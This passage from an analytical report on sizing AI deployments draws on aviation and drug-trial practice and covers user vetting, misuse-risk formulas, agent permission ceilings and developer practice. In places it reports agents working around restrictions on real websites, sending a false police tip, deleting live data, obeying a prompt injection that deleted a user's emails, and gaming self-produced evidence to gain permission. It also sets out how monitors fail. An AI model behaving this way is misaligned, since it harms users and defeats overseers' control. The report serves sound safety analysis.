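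The company can apply the ETOPS calculation to accidental failures, but it needs a different argument about attackers, because they deliberately try to make an AI system's safeguards fail together, which nobody does to an aircraft's engines. Suppose an agent attempts a forbidden payment once in 10,000 tasks, and a separate filter misses one such attempt in 1,000. If these failures are independent, a forbidden payment goes through once in ten million tasks. An attacker can provoke far more attempts than ordinary users do, and can remove the filter's protection by learning to disguise payments so that it always misses them.

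Engine shutdowns are also easier to count than most AI incidents, but they still needed a careful definition. Under the FAA's 2007 rule, a shutdown counts if a pilot briefly switches an engine off and on again, even if the engine then runs normally for the rest of the flight. It doesn't count if the control system restarts the engine by itself, or if the engine loses thrust but keeps running. An AI company would have to settle similar questions, such as whether a forbidden payment counts if the agent cancels it a second later. It should settle them before the stage starts, since the answers could determine whether it may expand the deployment.

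### What AI companies can borrow

Despite these differences, an AI company could also set limits for each stage of deployment in advance. Researchers in a dose-escalation trial write down the doses and the rules for moving between them before the first patient takes the drug, and airlines know what they must achieve to fly farther. The company's estimates of risk would be less reliable than those for engines, which is a reason to take smaller steps. Setting the limits early also makes them harder to relax once customers are waiting.

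The company can also write stopping rules in advance. In a 3+3 trial, two serious side effects at one dose stop any further dose increases, however promising the drug looks. For an AI agent, one confirmed leak of bank details might stop all new sign-ups until the company has found the cause. Where single errors are normal, as with wrong refunds, the company can use a sequential test to decide when there have been too many. Failures are easier to notice in medicine and aviation, because a patient's illness or an engine shutdown is usually obvious, while a data leak may go unnoticed.

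Independent monitoring matters at least as much for AI, where the company usually runs the tests, operates the system and earns the revenue. Many large drug trials have a data monitoring committee of outside experts who examine the results during the trial and can recommend stopping it. In aviation, the Code of Federal Regulations applies the same principle to maintenance. An airline generally can't service the same critical system on both engines during one visit. If it has to, it must use different technicians or have a second qualified person supervise, so that one person's mistake doesn't disable both engines. AI companies that use one model to do the work and a copy of it to check the work lack this protection.

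Drug companies and airlines must also keep monitoring safety after approval. An airline must report every unplanned engine shutdown on its ETOPS aircraft within 96 hours and investigate the cause. It must also report lesser problems, such as an engine that doesn't deliver the thrust the pilot wants. Manufacturers' regular reports include each airline's permitted diversion time and flight hours, so the FAA can compare the number of shutdowns with the amount of flying. AI incident reports would need the same kind of information to help decide how large a deployment should be. Ten wrong payments in a month could be a good or bad result, depending on how many payments the agent made and how many a person checked first.

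## How should access be set when a few users could cause the harm?

The limits in medicine and aviation mainly concern accidents, which increase with the number of patients or flights. Deliberate misuse doesn't grow that way. If a million more people use an AI model for homework, the chance that somebody uses it to build a weapon hardly changes. That chance depends on whether a person with the skill and motive has access, and on how much effort that person needs to get past the safeguards.

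### Why counting queries fails

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) calculates the risk of a type of cyberattack from the number of attackers, how many attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the harm a successful attempt does. The total number of queries isn't one of the factors. An attacker who needs 500 queries makes up a tiny share of a large company's traffic, and halving everyone else's use wouldn't affect the attack.

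Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates the risk that one person or a very small group deliberately starts an epidemic. The estimate combines the number of people who could make a dangerous virus, the share who would try in a given year, and the chance that an attempt causes an epidemic. Righetti estimates that, without safeguards, future AI able to coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning would raise the number of capable people from about 89,000 to 981,000, and the annual probability of such an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%. The probability rises less steeply because most of the newly capable people have less training in biology, and Righetti rates them as less likely to try. The estimates are very uncertain, with a 90% range of 0.15% to 13% for the higher probability.

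### Vetted and anonymous users

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each send a model ten queries a day. Anyone could join the first group anonymously, and one member in 1,000 has the intent and skill to cause serious harm. The company fills the second group by checking applicants from the same pool. Its checks stop 98% of the dangerous applicants, and also turn away 20% of the honest ones. On these hypothetical figures, the groups compare as follows:

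| | 1,000 anonymous users | 1,000 vetted users | 1,000 vetted users without filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of dangerous users | 1 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Chance that each one succeeds | 2% | 2% | 40% |
| Expected successful attacks | 0.02 | 0.0005 | 0.01 |

If the safeguards don't change, the company could admit 40,000 vetted users at the same risk as 1,000 anonymous ones. But companies often vet people to relax the safeguards for them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, mentions that Anthropic manually vets users whom it exempts from its filters against chemical and biological misuse. In the last column, removing the filters cancels most of the benefit of vetting.

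Stolen accounts can cancel the benefit of vetting. If attackers of this kind take over one vetted account in 10,000, the 1,000 accounts bring another 0.1 dangerous users on average, four times as many as the checks let through. Without filters, the vetted group would then carry 2.5 times the risk of the anonymous one. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an attacker who spent about three weeks using a key stolen from a customer. Fortune (2026) reports that outsiders gained access to a model that Anthropic had restricted to a short list of organisations, partly because one of the outsiders worked for a contractor.

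*Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a paper on giving cyber defenders better AI than attackers have, describes how vetting might work. An organisation applies, and the developer or a third party checks its legal status, its security practices and the backgrounds of particular staff. For riskier models, users might have to work from secured terminals in controlled facilities, which would make a stolen password much less useful.

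Checking who people are is easier than checking what they intend. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* describes scientists who hid the purpose of their research from Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic banned their accounts but remained uncertain about their aims. The scientists might have passed a check of their qualifications alone.

### Measuring the effort that safeguards cost

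In the example above, the attacker's chance of success was a guess. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, propose a way to estimate it. Their top-level claim is that an AI assistant with safeguards doesn't add more than a set amount of expected large-scale harm. They consider only novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and count only attempts that last more than two weeks.

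The developer first measures how much effort an attacker needs to get past the safeguards. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need. A red team then tries to get useful answers to them despite the safeguards, and the developer records how many requests each member gets answered in a given time. Account bans would interrupt this work, so the developer tells members when it would have banned them and adds the time needed to get a new account, which a separate team measures. Red-team members earn more if they succeed and own no shares in the company, since a shareholder might prefer the release to go ahead.

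Next, the developer estimates the risk that would exist without the assistant, using this formula:

Risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the average damage from a success, f(t) describes how much time people are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. The integral is the average chance of success over everyone who tries.

The developer then replaces p(t) with the chance of success for someone who has the assistant without its safeguards, and adjusts this for the red team's results. If an attacker needs r requests and makes Q a day, the work takes r/Q days without safeguards and r/Q + E(r) days with them, where E(r) is the time spent getting past them. The final step is to subtract the risk without any assistant from the risk with the protected one. Clymer and colleagues call the difference uplift. (Their printed formula for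 the risk without an assistant uses the curve for the unprotected one, but their definitions make clear that this is a slip.)

In a hypothetical example, the safeguards triple the time needed, so three months with the protected assistant achieve as much as one month with the unprotected one:

| Time a person will spend | Share of people | Chance of success with no assistant | With the unprotected assistant | With the protected assistant |
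|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 70% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 3 months | 25% | 0.1% | 4% | 0.5% |
| 9 months | 5% | 1% | 20% | 4% |
| Average | | 0.075% | 2.35% | 0.325% |

The protected assistant raises the average chance of success by 0.25 percentage points. With ten attempts a year, that is 0.025 extra successes a year, or one every 40 years. Without safeguards, there would be one extra success about every four years.

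The model assumes that attackers keep using the assistant however much time they lose, so it gives very strong safeguards a negative uplift, as if the assistant prevented attacks. A real attacker could stop using it, so the developer should never let p(t) for the protected assistant fall below its value without an assistant.

### A risk estimate that can shrink access

Safeguards that work at release may fail later, so Clymer and colleagues add three policies:

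1. Before release, the developer tests the model's dangerous capabilities and its safeguards, and deploys it only if the estimated risk is below the threshold.
2. During deployment, the red team keeps looking for weaknesses, including ones that other people have found and shared.
3. If the forecast risk is heading above the threshold, the developer corrects the deployment within a month, by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access.

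Correcting the deployment takes time, so the developer has to act on a forecast. If a correction takes a month, waiting until the risk reaches the threshold would leave the risk too high for a month. The developer instead estimates how high the risk could get over the coming month if the safeguards suddenly stopped working.

Clymer and colleagues estimate this with a simulation. Attackers start at random times, and at a chosen moment someone releases a method that defeats the safeguards on any request. The number of successful attacks doesn't jump at once, because attackers still need time to finish the work. In their example, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, so a one-month response is fast enough. They call the one-month figure arbitrary, and the three-month figure comes from example inputs.

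The margin disappears if the developer takes ten weeks to notice the weakness. The simulation also assumes that the number of attempts stays the same, although news of an easy method might attract more people. Some attacks are far too quick for a monthly response. Anthropic's account of misuse describes a breach of a software company in which only hours passed between first access and bulk data theft. Clymer and colleagues leave fast threats as an open question. For such threats, the developer has to limit access beforehand.

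For slower threats, this method gives a sizing rule more timely evidence than a clean record does. If the company expects an attack once in 40 years, two years without one are almost no evidence that the safeguards still work, but the red team's results can reveal a change within days. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a summary by AISI, the UK institute whose staff co-wrote the paper, describes using such measurements to set thresholds for decisions about deployment and access.

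The number of users doesn't appear in the formula, so the company must also estimate what share of attackers could get access. Suppose its risk budget is 0.05 extra successes a year. The assistant in the example adds 0.025, so the company can open it to everyone. If a new method then makes the safeguards useless and the company can't fix them, its added risk would eventually rise to about 0.23. To stay within budget, the company must restrict access so that only about a fifth of attackers can get in. It can widen access again once the red team needs as much time as before to defeat the safeguards. Restricting access doesn't take back answers attackers already have, which is another reason to act on the forecast.

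### How much depends on expert estimates

The red team measures only E(r). Experts must estimate the number of attempts, the damage, the time people will spend and the chance of success without an assistant, and they judge the effect of the unprotected assistant from tests of its capabilities. In the example, if the share of people who would spend nine months rose from 5% to 10%, and the share who would spend one month fell to 65%, the uplift would rise by 60%. Clymer and colleagues describe their model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Choosing cautious values helps, but they warn that too much caution leads to false alarms and needless burdens on companies.

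Experts can overestimate how much AI helps novices. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested whether AI models helped novices with laboratory work. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 forecasters and experts to predict the result. The median prediction was that 27% of the novices with AI would complete three core tasks, compared with 12% of those with only the internet. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%, a difference that could easily be chance. Virologists, who knew the work best, made the least accurate predictions.

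If a developer had used the 27% as the chance of success, its risk estimate would have been about five times too high. Experts can also underestimate risk, and Parry and colleagues note that AI has beaten most near-term forecasts on benchmarks. The trial is only weak evidence that AI doesn't help, because few people in either group succeeded, those with AI got further on some of the steps, and models have improved greatly since mid-2025.

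Even if experts knew how much AI helps in the laboratory, they would still have to judge how much it raises the risk of an attack. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a trial in which AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. The forecasters' median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert expected the annual risk of a similar event to rise from 0.3% to 1.5% if models gained several hypothetical abilities. The surveys posed different conditions, so their results don't contradict each other, but a company willing to accept a risk of up to 1% could reach opposite decisions depending on which figure it used.

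### Attackers who wait and users who find weaknesses

Attackers can wait until everyone has access, so a year without misuse among vetted users provides hardly any evidence about what will happen when the company stops vetting.

The delay can still be useful if defenders have access in the meantime. Anthropic gave one restricted model to about 40 technology firms first so that they could fix security flaws before attackers could exploit them, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*. Leicht's *cut off* describes a longer sequence in which defenders get a model first, then trusted customers, and everyone else perhaps only when it is no longer among the best. Giving defenders early access works well for software flaws because they may fix the flaws before attackers get the model. It works less well for biological weapons because a few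 months of software updates cannot protect a population from a new virus. Before opening access, the company should recalculate the risk using the defences actually in place.

Opening access also weakens the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues point out that people with no harmful intent may find ways around them and share their methods. If one user in 100,000 does so each month, a company with 1,000 users has a 1% chance of a case in a given month, but a company with a million users should expect ten. Their safety case requires each red team member to be more skilled than the average novice attacker, but a few dozen skilled people may still miss workarounds that a million users find.

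Rewards for reporting weaknesses can turn some of those users into extra testers, and in the example safety case the developer updates its safeguards every 24 hours. The simulation also helps because it models a complete failure of the safeguards. If the company could still respond in time, a larger pool of users doesn't undermine the safety case. Otherwise, the company should keep the release small enough that a failure is unlikely.

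### Who gets in

Vetting favours organisations that are easy to check. A large bank can provide company records and a security audit, while an independent researcher may have neither. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, raises accountability as its main concern about tiered access: who sets the tiers, by what published criteria, and what people can do if they are refused access. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that restricted releases could concentrate power over AI.

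Countries can lose access too. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two models, and the company suspended access for all customers to avoid breaking the order. RUSI expects such restrictions to push other countries towards models whose weights anyone can download. That would reduce safety as well as fairness, because nobody can vet the users of those models.

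Part of the answer is to vet users by criteria that small organisations can meet. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) promises clear, objective criteria and automated identity checks, so that the company doesn't decide arbitrarily who may defend themselves. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that the programme was to cover thousands of individuals. But OpenAI acknowledges that it may know less about who is using a model, and why, when people reach it through another company's platform. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes making models of limited ability openly available for learning and requiring identity checks and monitoring only for more capable ones. This would spare most people the checks, but a small security firm that needs the strongest model would still have to pass them, and published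 criteria and a right of appeal would help it more than a promise of openness.

### Models that nobody can withdraw

None of this works once a developer has published a model's weights, because the developer can no longer monitor the model's use or withdraw it, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out. Users can easily switch off filters that are separate from the model, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, and enough further training can undo any safeguard inside it. Once one person has done this, others can download the altered version.

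In Clymer and colleagues' model, E(r) falls to almost zero and the third policy is no longer available. The developer therefore has to show that the unprotected model stays within budget. The assistant in the example would fail because it would add 0.23 successes a year, above the budget of 0.05, and the developer couldn't stop the risk from continuing in later years. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) likewise concludes that developers must set the margin of safety differently for such models.

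Publishing weights remains an option. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes choosing among several degrees of openness based on demonstrated safety. A developer could also offer the model through an interface first and publish the weights only if tests without safeguards show little uplift. The interface stage would show what people use the model for, but not what they could do after retraining it.

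Published models also affect the case for restricting others. If attackers can already download something nearly as good, a new restricted model adds less to the existing risk. OpenAI found that its open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model at the time on a test of practical biological knowledge. But if every developer counts only the risk its own model adds, each can find its release acceptable while the total risk keeps rising. Anthropic's *Risk Report* therefore assesses both the risk the company's models add and the risk if all developers had similar models and safeguards.

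## How much permission should an AI agent be given?

Vetting keeps out people who mean harm, but an agent can also do damage while working for an honest user. A company can limit that damage by restricting what the agent may do.

### One coding task at five permission levels

Suppose the company with the refund agent finds that its software rounds some refunds up to the next dollar, and it asks a coding agent to fix the bug. The worst outcome depends on the agent's permission level:

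| Permission | What the agent does | A worst outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Reads the code and error logs to find the cause | It copies a password from the code into its own log |
| Suggest | Writes a few lines for a developer to copy | The developer copies in a faulty line |
| Edit with approval | Changes many files, once a developer approves | The developer misses an edit that turns off a fraud check |
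| Act reversibly | Puts the new version into service by itself | Nobody can get a refund until staff restore the old version |
| Act irreversibly | Also pays customers to correct past refunds | It sends money to thousands of wrong accounts |

A reviewer can make a bad outcome rarer without making it less harmful. If the agent writes a dangerous fix once in 1,000 tasks and a developer catches nine out of ten of these, a dangerous fix still gets through once in 10,000 tasks. The agent's permission level determines how much harm that fix can do.

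Even read access carries some risk. In *Soei*, Khan and K S (2026) examined 45 sessions in which one developer worked with a coding agent. They found strings that looked like passwords or access keys in 16 of the sessions, and the agent had often repeated these strings in its own messages and commands.

Whether people can undo an action depends on where it takes effect. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent's changes to stored code as reversible, but not its commands to a chemical plant. The new refund software falls in between. Staff can restore the old version in minutes, but they can't easily recover money the new version has already paid out. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) mentions a provider that separated its development database from its live one only after a coding agent had deleted live data.

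### Rules for raising and lowering permission

Several schemes from 2026 set out how an agent could move between permission levels. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) sets permissions separately for each skill, so an agent might answer routine emails alone but need approval for contracts. With each skill, the agent at first only observes. It then writes drafts in isolation, later produces work that takes effect once a person approves it, and finally acts alone under monitoring.

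A person decides when the agent may start drafting. Every later promotion has these conditions:

- People corrected a smaller share of the agent's outputs in the latest batch than three batches earlier.
- That share is no higher than a set limit.
- If the company has a validated way to score quality, enough of the outputs meet a set standard.
- A person authorises the promotion, and the system records it.

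The agent is demoted automatically when the correction rate rises above another limit or the agent's inputs become too unfamiliar. Weber and Taneja don't give values for these limits or for the size of a batch.

In a hypothetical case, people review an agent's outputs in batches of 50 and correct ten in the first batch, then seven, four and two. If the limit is a 5% correction rate, the agent qualifies after the fourth batch. But with two corrections in 50, the true rate could still be about 12%, and 50 outputs are too few to reliably detect failures that happen once in 10,000. Under the rule as written, even an agent that never needs a correction can't qualify, because it can't improve.

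A low correction rate can also mean that the reviewer has stopped checking carefully. Weber and Taneja therefore recommend planting errors from time to time. If the reviewer catches 15 of 20 planted errors, the 4% correction rate in the last batch suggests a true error rate of about 5.3%, and the agent no longer qualifies.

The pilot used a language model to judge the quality of outputs from 40 to 60 prompts in each condition. It didn't test promotion or demotion.

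Zheng and colleagues, who work at ExxonMobil, rate an agent's capability and its permission on separate five-level scales. Capability sets the highest permission the agent could have, and reviewers then use the company's risk questionnaire to decide whether to allow less. One system can plan and carry out repairs to drilling data by itself, but people supervise it because a bad repair could corrupt other data. Another could carry out tasks for oil-field engineers but is only allowed to advise them, partly because installing wrongly sized equipment in a well is irreversible.

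The framework has no numerical thresholds. ExxonMobil has deployed both systems, but Zheng and colleagues report no data on incidents. The examples therefore show that reviewers can apply the framework, but not that it prevents harm. The framework also allows a company to give an agent more permission when the agent itself hasn't improved, for instance if the company gets better at reversing bad repair jobs.

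*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) ties an agent's permission to evidence that still applies. Suppose a company tested a trading agent in calm markets. If the market becomes turbulent, the test results are still genuine, but they no longer support letting the agent trade alone. The system then cuts the agent's permission, perhaps to smaller trades or recommendations only. It can restore the permission when the evidence applies again, but never beyond a limit set by the responsible person or organisation.

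Shajari's system also numbers each version of the agent's permission. If the agent creates an order under version 41 and the system cuts its trading limit before the order goes out, a final check rejects the order because version 42 is now in force. Shajari tested the software, including this check, in simulated trading. The tests are evidence that the mechanism works in that setting, but not that it prevents harm in real markets. Each field has to define its own thresholds.

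Khan and K S propose that coding agents should be allowed to build on each other's work only when independent checks support at least 95% of their claims to have finished a task. In the sessions they studied, the figure was 42%. Their software could detect only that a check had run, not whether the code had passed. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, likewise want more test scenarios and a higher pass mark at each successive permission level, but they present this as a design requirement, not a tested result.

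### A ceiling that good performance can't raise

An agent can change after a user has approved it. It may save a new instruction in its memory, gain a tool or hand part of the job to another agent. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, ask when the user's approval should survive such changes. In their model, the user fixes three things when granting permission:

- The effect ceiling, B, is the largest set of effects the agent may ever have under this grant.
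- The starting permission, P₀, is the part of that set the agent may use at first.
- A list names the kinds of change that the grant survives. Zhang and Zhang call it the transition envelope.

From then on, the agent's active permission is whatever part of the requested permission lies within the ceiling:

active permission = requested permission ∩ B

The system can always reduce the active permission. To add to it or swap one permission for another, the agent must meet the evidence conditions set out in the grant. Only a new grant from the user can raise the ceiling.

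For the rounding bug, the ceiling might allow the agent to read the code, edit the refund files and run tests. The agent starts with permission to read and edit, and later requests permission to run tests and release the new version. It may run the tests if the evidence is good enough, but it may not release the new version however good the evidence is, because the ceiling doesn't allow it.

The list of permitted changes applies separately from the ceiling. Suppose the list covers revised plans but not new tools. If somebody adds a tool that can reach the internet, a monitor suspends the grant before the agent's next protected action. It does so even if that action is well within the ceiling, because the user never assessed an agent with that tool.

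Zhang and Zhang describe six kinds of change to watch for:

- changes to the model, its instructions or its memory
- new or altered tools
- handing work to other agents
- a new phase of the task, such as going from testing code to publishing it
- outside content, such as a web page, that becomes a lasting influence on the agent
- changes to the safeguards themselves

A new phase is easy to miss because the agent and its tools can stay the same while the consequences of its next action become much more serious.

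Their main theorem states that every protected effect falls within a ceiling that the user issued, under four assumptions:

1. Every protected effect has to pass through a monitor outside the agent.
2. An action's real effects never go beyond the effects that the monitor has verified in the request.
3. All active permission, including any that the agent passes to other agents, stays within a ceiling that the user issued.
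4. The agent can't alter the monitor.

The proof is a chain of sets, each contained in the next:

real effects ⊆ requested effects ⊆ active permission ⊆ B

The second assumption is demanding. Suppose someone changes the testing tool to also send its results to an outside server, and the monitor doesn't detect the change. The monitor still treats each request to use the tool as a local test and allows it, so every run sends data outside the company. Zhang and Zhang prove that unless the monitor has an accurate enough view of the agent's tools, there is no limit on how many effects can exceed the ceiling this way.

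The theorem also treats each effect separately. An agent with permission to read a secret and to send a message could leak the secret by combining the two. Zhang and Zhang offer no general method for choosing the ceiling, and they haven't measured how often permissions remain in place after the conditions that justified them have ended.

### Evidence that the agent produces itself

Schemes for promoting an agent to higher permission levels often rely on passed tests and a good history, much of which the agent produces itself. Zhang and Zhang show that if an agent can produce all the evidence it needs to reach the ceiling, the system guarantees only that its permissions won't exceed that ceiling, whatever the agent's current level. An attacker who controls the agent could have it behave well until it gets the permission the attacker needs. The company should therefore judge the worst case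 as if the agent already had every permission the ceiling allows.

Such evidence is still useful for judging reliability. An agent that often breaks the code should have less freedom than one that rarely does. But to guarantee a limit below the ceiling, the company has to make promotion depend on something the agent can't produce, such as an independent evaluation or a person's signature. The signature that the Digital Apprentice requires adds little security if the person only looks at a record the agent could have manipulated. A confidence horizon can guide how many tasks the agent does under its ceiling, but it can't justify raising the ceiling.

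A fixed limit can make the worst case easy to calculate. If the refund agent may pay at most $50 per refund and make at most 20 refunds a day, it can lose no more than $1,000 a day, however unreliable it is. The company then doesn't need much confidence in the agent, as long as it is confident that the monitor will enforce these limits. If there is a 1% chance that the monitor doesn't work, and the agent could then lose up to $1 million a day, the bound on the expected loss rises from $1,000 to about $11,000 a day.

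Under such a scheme, active permission also tends to rise to the ceiling and stay there. Zhang and Zhang suggest removing any permission that the agent hasn't used for a while. This limits the damage from accidents, but it doesn't improve the guarantee against an attacker, because the agent can earn the permission back.

### Harms that take several steps

Some harms require a series of steps. To copy itself to another server, an agent might have to rent the server, log in, install software and start it. Testers can start the agent at the beginning of each step and see whether it succeeds. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the agent never succeeds in testing, the amount of use that record can certify depends on what the agent loses when it fails.

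In the paper's example, an agent tries each of four steps ten times and fails all 40 attempts. The evaluator wants 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing all four steps in deployment. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, the paper's formula allows up to 169 single-step attempts, and a computer-assisted proof raises that limit to 185. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same test results support only ten attempts.

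The difference comes from how many successes the agent needs in a row. At 97.5% confidence, 40 failures are still compatible with an 8.8% chance of success at every step, since (1 − 0.088)^40 is about 0.025. An agent that always goes back to the start must pass all four steps without a failure. In B attempts, there are only B − 3 places where such a run could begin, so the chance of completing the series is at most:

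(B − 3) × 0.088⁴

An agent that keeps its progress needs only four successes in total, with any number of failures between them. With an 8.8% chance at each step, its chances are far higher:

| Attempts in deployment | Chance if failures erase all progress | Chance if the agent keeps its progress |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | At most 0.04% | 0.8% |
| 100 | At most 0.6% | 98% |

Permission to save files or notes can therefore matter as much as permission to act. If saving lets the agent resume where it failed, the same clean test results justify far less use, and the gap widens as deployments grow. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate that certifying a million attempts with at most a one in 10,000 chance of completing four steps requires about 1,200 failed test attempts if failures erase all progress, and about 16 million if the agent keeps its progress.

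The proof assumes that no step is easier in deployment than in the tests, whatever the agent has already tried, and that the agent can't skip steps or find another route. The tests don't check these assumptions. An agent would violate them if it learned from its failures or found a password that works at every step. The 40 failures come from a 2024 evaluation of Gemini 1.0 models, so the example illustrates the method but doesn't set a safe limit for current agents.

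### Re-checking an agent after a change

When a company changes an agent's permissions or its model, it has to find out how much of its old evidence still applies. Zhao and colleagues do this by replaying old logs. They study agents whose commands pass through a gate, which can run a command, end the task, or block the command and let the agent try something else.

To assess a new gate, the company replays each logged task up to the first point where the new gate would have acted differently. If there is no such point, the company keeps the old result. If the new gate would have ended the task, the company counts any harm up to then and applies a value it has already set for unfinished tasks. If the agent would have carried on after a refusal, the company can't tell from the log what the agent would have done next, so it has to restore a saved copy of the system from that moment and run the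 agent again.

They tested this on 7,200 logged tasks and two gates that refuse risky commands. Harm meant breaking the rules of the test environment:

| | Harm rate from the log alone | After rerunning the blocked tasks | In live tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate 1 | 24% to 35% | 27.9% | 28.8% |
| Gate 2 | 10% to 45% | 15.8% | 16.5% |

Approval required harm of at most 25% and a minimum task success rate. The log alone wasn't enough to decide on either gate. Using the reruns, the researchers rejected gate 1 and approved gate 2, which matched the results of the live tests. The reruns took about half the agent calls that a live test would have needed.

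Logs are much better for checking the effect of reducing an agent's permissions than the effect of expanding them. A log from an agent with wide permissions contains the actions that a stricter gate would stop, but a log from a restricted agent doesn't show what it would do with more freedom. Months of good behaviour by an agent that needed approval for every edit are therefore little evidence of how it would act alone.

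Replay helped even less with a new model. The new model acted differently from the old one in all 99 logged tasks that the researchers checked, so the log couldn't be used to determine the outcome of any of them. Replay also assumes that the agent doesn't know about the new gate. When the researchers told the agent about a gate in its instructions, the agent gave up on tasks more often than replay had predicted.

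### Anthropic's suspension of internet access

In October 2026, Anthropic suspended its models' live internet access in all internal evaluations because Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. The company's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reports that in most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic suspended access even though it called the impact minimal.

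Cutting the number of users would have helped little here, because the actions took place during Anthropic's own tests and internal work. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a narrower control that Anthropic had already built. A classifier looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic had also found that models had made use of misconfigured test environments, although none of these cases compromised outside systems. Such mistakes can undermine the first assumption of Zhang and Zhang's theorem, because they may let an agent reach something without going through the monitor.

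The suspension came months after at least one of the incidents. Fortune reported that in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". A rule that automatically cuts an agent's permission can take effect only after the failure is detected.

Removing internet access also has a drawback for safety, because tests without it provide less evidence about how a model behaves online. Before restoring access, a developer would need evidence from other sources, such as tests on realistic copies of websites or a small pilot like those companies have run for browser agents.

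### Many users with little permission, or a few with a lot

A company can often choose between giving many people a restricted agent and giving a few people a powerful one. Suppose that a coding agent makes a serious mistake in one of every 1,000 tasks, and that each user gives it 100 tasks a month. The company has two hypothetical options:

| | 10,000 users, changes to separate copies of the code only | 10 users, changes to the live payment system |
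|---|---|---|
| Tasks per month | 1 million | 1,000 |
| Expected serious mistakes | 1,000 | 1 |
| Cost of a mistake | $100 to undo | A one in ten chance of a $5 million outage |
| Expected cost per month | $100,000 | $500,000 |

The larger deployment makes 1,000 times as many mistakes, but its expected cost is a fifth as high. It also produces better evidence, because about 1,000 mistakes a month are enough to measure the mistake rate to within roughly 6%. With the powerful agent, the company would wait ten months on average for the first outage, which would cost $5 million.

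The comparison can reverse if restricted agents can do something irreversible. Ten thousand agents that can read medical records may be more dangerous than ten that can restart a server, because nobody can undo a leak. A shared fault could also make all 10,000 agents damage their copies of the code in the same hour, and the company would have too few staff to repair them all. Permissions that are harmless separately can also do harm together. If one agent can read customer records and another can send email, together they can leak the records. Shajari leaves this problem to future work.

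### The cost of constant approval requests

Asking a person to approve every action uses up the reviewer's attention, so giving an agent wide permission this way is riskier than it seems. Zhang and Zhang identify consent fatigue as a drawback of repeated confirmation, though they don't measure it. Suppose a developer reviews 60 requests a day, spending 30 seconds on each. If the developer catches 90% of the dangerous requests when alert but only 50% when tired, they will miss five times as many when tired.

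Approvals also cause delays. In the 45 sessions that Khan and K S studied, there were 195 gaps of more than 30 minutes before the developer came back, and half of them lasted at least two and a half hours. An agent that needed approval for its next edit during such a gap would have had to wait.

The company can reduce the number of requests by letting the agent make reversible changes up to a fixed limit and ask only about irreversible ones. If three of the 60 requests are for irreversible changes, the developer can spend ten minutes on each in the same half hour.

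## What do AI developers do now?

AI developers already limit who may use a new system and what the system may do, and they sometimes give uncertainty as a reason. To judge whether confidence in the system's safety determined those limits, it helps to know, for each release, what evidence the developer cited, how it limited exposure, and what would widen or narrow that limit.

An early example is GPT-2, a text-writing model that OpenAI announced in February 2019 and released in stages. OpenAI worried that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam, so it first published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It published larger versions in May and August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Anyone could download each version, so the stages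 limited the model's strength rather than the number of users. OpenAI could pause between stages, but it could not withdraw a version it had published. The lack of visible misuse was also weak evidence about the full model, because the public had only had access to weaker versions.

### A browser agent in three stages

In August 2025 Anthropic began a pilot of an agent that reads web pages, clicks buttons and fills in forms in the user's own browser. The main danger was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for the agent in a web page or email. *Piloting Claude for Chrome* describes a test in which an email claimed that the user's messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and the agent deleted them without asking. Across 123 test cases, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.2% with them. Anthropic offered the agent to 1,000 subscribers on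 its Max plan.

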